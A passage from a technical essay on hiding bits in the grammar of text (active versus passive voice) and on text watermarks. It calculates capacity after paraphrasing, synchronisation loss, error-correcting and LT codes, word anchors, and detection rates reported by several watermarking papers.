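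Four changes of voice per 100 pairs probably affect more than 4% of the clauses that could switch, because many sentences have no such clause. If these sentences had as many switchable clauses as those in the *Wall Street Journal*, about 0.43 each, roughly one switchable clause in ten would differ in voice. A marked text could lose more than that, because the simple active-passive code makes half of its switchable clauses passive. Most switchable clauses in ordinary news are active, so a writer with ordinary habits would tend to turn many of those passives back.

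The estimate has other weaknesses. Two journalists may have reported the same event separately, so neither text in a pair is necessarily a rewrite of the other. The rate also depends on the material. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) found diathesis alternation substantially more often in a second collection than in ETPC.

Language models can make these changes on request. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers tried several models and styles of prompt before settling on a ChatGPT prompt that asked for loose paraphrases with a different syntactic structure. The prompt suggested switching between active and passive and changing main and relative clauses. It also told the model to use clefts sparingly and only where they sound natural, which may mean that earlier attempts had produced too many.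 A paraphraser might therefore add clefts to a text as well as remove them. None of this shows how often a model changes the grammar without such instructions.

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could mark a text, have several models paraphrase it, match each carrier with its new version, and count the flipped bits for each construction.

### The price of a flip

Suppose a text has 0.3 carriers per sentence and each holds one bit, which gives the payload that Murphy and Vogel reported. A 128-bit message then takes about 427 sentences. If a paraphraser flips each form independently with probability *e*, a carrier can hold at most

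*C* = 1 − H(*e*) bits,

where H is the binary entropy used earlier for construction frequencies.

| Forms flipped | Maximum bits per carrier | Maximum payload per sentence | Sentences for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.3 | 427 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.214 | 598 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.159 | 804 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.083 | 1,535 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.036 | 3,595 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | impossible |

Flipping a fifth of the forms removes almost three quarters of the capacity, because the receiver doesn't know which fifth is wrong. If half the forms flip, the ones that arrive have no connection with the ones the sender chose, and the capacity is zero. Above half, the capacity rises again, and if every form flips, the receiver can recover the whole message by swapping the 0s and 1s.

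A paraphraser who prefers the active will do most of the damage in one direction. If a share *a* of the passives becomes active and all the actives stay as they are, the maximum per carrier is

*C* = log₂(1 + (1 − *a*) × *a*^(*a*/(1 − *a*))).

If rewriting makes half the passives active, each carrier can hold at most log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits. The payload falls to 0.097 bits per sentence, and the message takes 1,326 sentences. To reach this limit, the sender has to make 40 per cent of the carriers passive. A sender who keeps to 10 per cent, so that the text looks ordinary to an observer, can store only 0.19 bits per carrier and needs about 2,300 sentences.

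If rewriting makes every passive clause active, the capacity is zero, because all possible messages produce the same text and no code can distinguish them. Editors who follow a publisher's style guide that advises against the passive can have nearly the same effect.

All these limits assume intact synchronisation.

### When the receiver loses count

In a 128-bit message, switching one carrier to its other form causes one error. If a rewrite removes a carrier instead, every later bit moves up one place and has an even chance of being wrong, so losing one carrier at a random place causes about 32 errors on average. If one sentence in 20 gains or loses a carrier, the receiver can expect to read only about six bits before the first misalignment.

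Most of this damage comes from the receiver not knowing which carriers were affected. If a fifth of the carriers vanished and the receiver could see which ones, the other four fifths would still be readable, and the message would take 534 sentences, about a third of what it takes when a fifth of the forms flip.

Tests of two 2026 watermarks provide evidence of how paraphrasers disturb sentence order. Both watermarks steer a language model while it writes, so that the meanings of its sentences fit a secret pattern. Neither hides anything in syntax, so the tests show what happens to sentence boundaries and order but not whether a passive stays passive.

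Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that the number of sentences changed in most cases. In one baseball report, a sentence used "while" to join the results of different players. GPT-3.5 split the sentence in two and started the second with "Meanwhile". In a scheme that hides bits in the position of adverbial clauses, this split would destroy the carrier, because it leaves no clause to move.

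The count understates the damage because one split and one merger leave a text with the same number of sentences. But GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and newer models may treat sentence boundaries differently.

Li and colleagues then measured how often their watermark and SemStamp, an older one, could still be detected. In SemStamp, each sentence's pattern depends on the sentence before it, so changing one sentence also damages the pattern in the next. The table shows the share of marked texts detected in one of their tests, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of unmarked texts.

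| Paraphraser | Works on | SemStamp | AliMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.4% | 100.0% |
| Pegasus | single sentences | 70.8% | 95.6% |
| Parrot | single sentences | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| DIPPER | whole texts | 26.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | whole texts | 22.0% | 66.6% |

Paraphrasers that rewrite whole texts and can split or merge sentences weaken both watermarks far more. They may also change the wording more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. Li and colleagues isolated it by deleting a fifth of the sentences at random and leaving the rest untouched, and SemStamp's detection rate fell to around 50 per cent.

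AliMark withstands rewriting better because its detector aligns the text with the secret pattern instead of relying on a simple count. The pattern is a long string of bits, with eight bits for each sentence. The detector tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in the middle, one change at a time. It then lines up each version with the secret string and finds the match with the lowest penalty. Skipping or inserting a sentence adds eight points, and each wrong bit adds one. Because the detector never combines these changes, it can't fully repair a text with several splits or mergers.

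This method can prove that a text is marked, but a receiver can't use it directly to read an unknown message, because there is no known string to compare the text with. It would suit a publisher who gives each buyer a differently marked copy. The publisher can compare a leaked copy with every buyer's string, but needs a much stricter threshold, because a 5 per cent false alarm rate across 1,000 buyers would wrongly flag about 50 of them.

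Reordering sentences causes similar trouble. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines watermarks that use a different part of the key for each position in the text. If a paraphraser rearranges the sentences, the detector compares each one with the wrong part of the key, and the detection rate drops by up to 40 per cent. The paper's method avoids this by applying the same pattern to every sentence. The paper reports detection rates of up to 90.2 per cent after paraphrasing that changes whole paragraphs, with 1 per cent false alarms. The method is slow because the model generates about 47 tokens for every one in the finished text.

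Using the same pattern in every sentence also prevents the text from carrying a message, because the receiver cannot tell a 0 from a 1. The syntactic equivalent would be a text with too many passives throughout, which an observer could count without a key.

### Repetition and error-correcting codes

The simplest protection is to store each bit several times and take a majority vote, as Gupta and colleagues did with their word counts. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, this is expensive:

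| Copies of each bit | Sentences for 128 bits | Wrong bits expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 427 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 2,134 | 7.4 |
| 25 | 10,667 | 0.05 |

With 25 copies, the whole message arrives intact about 95 per cent of the time, but the text needed to carry them fills a long book. Better error-correcting codes spread each bit over many carriers and can come closer to the limit of 1,535 sentences. They approach it only for long messages, so a 128-bit message would still need more sentences than that.

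The receiver can do better by knowing which change the paraphraser makes more often. If passives often become active but actives never become passive, a single surviving passive proves that the bit was a 1, even if the other copies are active. When half the passives survive, ten copies, which take 4,267 sentences, are enough to recover the message about 94 per cent of the time. This rule becomes unreliable if the paraphraser turns even a few actives into passives.

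Extra copies also make the hidden bits easier to detect. A text of 1,535 sentences has about 460 carriers, and the sender has to change about 230 of them instead of 64. This gives an observer who counts constructions far more evidence.

Voting also cannot restore synchronisation if a vanished carrier shifts all the later copies. The sender could divide the text into blocks and restart the count in each, but block size is hard to choose. If one sentence in 20 gains or loses a carrier, a block of 20 sentences escapes damage 36 per cent of the time, but it holds only six bits, which leaves little room for a check to detect damage. A block of 100 sentences holds 30 bits and has room for a check, but it escapes damage only 0.6 per cent of the time.

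*RMCW* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a code-based watermark designed for text with missing words. A secret key sorts the model's vocabulary into numbered groups, and at each step the model favours words from the group that the code prescribes. The code makes the group numbers at regular intervals fit a simple polynomial, much as points can fit a straight line. The detector searches for these patterns anywhere in the text, so it works even when the number of words missing before them is unknown.

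The table compares this watermark with PRC, an earlier one that also uses an error-correcting code. It shows the share of marked 500-token texts detected at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Change to the text | PRC | RMCW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Deletion of random words | 55.2% | 90.0% |
| Deletion in bursts | 45.9% | 98.1% |
| Synonym substitution | 29.9% | 86.6% |
| Paraphrasing | 8.4% | 8.3% |

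The new design almost removes the damage from bursts of deletions but doesn't help against paraphrasing. Clever decoding can correct for the lost count after deletions because most of the original words are still there. A paraphraser replaces the words, and decoding can't restore information that is no longer in the text. A syntactic code would fail for the same reason if a paraphraser changed most of the constructions. RMCW also detects only that a text is marked, which is easier than recovering a message.

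In generated text, an altered word can damage the rest of the message just as an inconsistent token can. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion language model, which can write parts of a text in parallel, to find positions where an edit does less harm. It combines these positions with error-correcting codes, and its receiver also searches nearby positions when extracting the bits.

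### Anchoring bits to words that survive

A receiver who recognises a carrier by its content doesn't have to count. *Robust Multi-bit Natural Language Watermarking through Invariant Features* (Yoo, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to word substitution. It begins with the same analogy to image watermarks as Topkara and colleagues, but readers would notice a mark in the most important words of a text, so the method leaves those words alone and uses them as anchors. For example, it can hide a bit in the word next to a name.

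The anchors were tested on film reviews in which 5 per cent of the words in each sentence were deleted, inserted or replaced. The table shows how often the program chose the same positions before and after the edits. ContextLS is an earlier method without anchors.

| Edit | ContextLS | Keywords as anchors | Grammatical roles as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 65.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| Insertion | 60.8% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
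| Substitution | 64.6% | 97.4% | 94.9% |

These edits are much milder than a paraphrase. They change one word in a 20-word sentence and none in a sentence of fewer than ten words, and Yoo and colleagues discarded any edited text whose similarity to the original was below 0.98.

Even when the program finds the right position, it still has to produce the same list of possible words as before, and a nearby edit can change that list. Yoo and colleagues retrained their language model to give steadier lists, which raised the share of exact matches by 7 to 15 percentage points. Hiding information in the voice of a sentence avoids this problem because voice has only two forms, active and passive.

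Grammatical roles would be poor anchors for a voice code, because switching a sentence between active and passive to write a bit changes the roles. In "The nurse opened the window", the words "nurse", "opened" and "window" are better anchors because they appear in both the active and the passive version.

A scheme could feed these words and the secret key into a hash function to decide which part of the message the sentence carries. Moving the sentence to another page would then make no difference. If one of the words changed, the receiver would assign the sentence's bit to the wrong place, but the rest of the message would stay synchronised.

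Suppose that a paraphraser flips 20 per cent of the forms and 5 per cent of the anchors also fail. The bit from a failed anchor is right half the time by chance, so the total error rate is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.215.

The message then takes at least about 1,710 sentences, up from 1,535 with perfect anchors. If 39 per cent of the anchors failed, roughly the rate for ContextLS after insertions, it would take about 4,300.

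Anchors have their own drawback. The hash places bits at random, so if each sentence carries one of the 128 message bits, some bits will have several carriers and others none. With 138 carriers, about 43 bits would have none.

*Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization* (2026) uses LT codes to deal with gaps of this kind in generated text. It treats symbols that have lost their place as erased and recovers the message from the rest. In an LT code, each symbol combines several parts of the message. Suppose that the message is 1, 0, 1 and three carriers hold these values:

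- the first bit XOR the second bit = 1
- the second bit XOR the third bit = 1
- the third bit = 1

The third bit is 1, so the second must be 0 and the first must be 1. Any large enough set of such equations will recover the message, no matter which carriers have vanished. If the hash picks a random half of the message bits for each carrier, 138 intact carriers are enough to recover all 128 bits 99.9 per cent of the time. That takes 460 sentences. LT codes combine fewer bits at a time, which makes the equations faster to solve, but they need somewhat more carriers.

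A flipped form still makes an equation false, and solving that equation with the others can spread the error through the message. The sender therefore also needs error correction, and the limits for flipped forms still apply.

The choice of anchors matters more in a real paraphrase than in Yoo and colleagues' test. In the pair about the court order, "him" corresponds to "Zuccarini" and "magistrate" to "judge". A program that used the person and the official as anchors would lose both, but "bail" and "Fort Lauderdale" would survive because they appear in both texts. Across ETPC, replacements of words and names are about 35 times as common as diathesis alternations, so the anchors may be less stable than the voice they are meant to protect.

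Two sentences are less likely to have the same anchor if it is made of several words, but all the words have to survive. If each of three words has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, all three survive 86 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, that falls to 51 per cent.

### Proving that a mark is there

An owner who only wants to prove that a text is marked needs much less of the mark to survive. Suppose the owner hides a secret random pattern of 100 bits in 100 carriers, which takes about 334 sentences. In an unmarked text, about 50 of the carriers will match by chance. If a paraphraser flips 20 per cent of the forms in the marked text and synchronisation holds, about 80 will match. An unmarked text has less than a one in a billion chance of matching 80 or more.

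The publisher with 1,000 buyers could use the same test if each buyer's copy has its own pattern. The chance that any innocent buyer's pattern reaches 80 matches is about one in two million. The test still works if an editor makes half the passives active. About 75 carriers will still match, which would happen by chance in about one unmarked text in 3.5 million. But if an editor makes every carrier active, the owner will find about 50 matches, the same as in an unmarked text.
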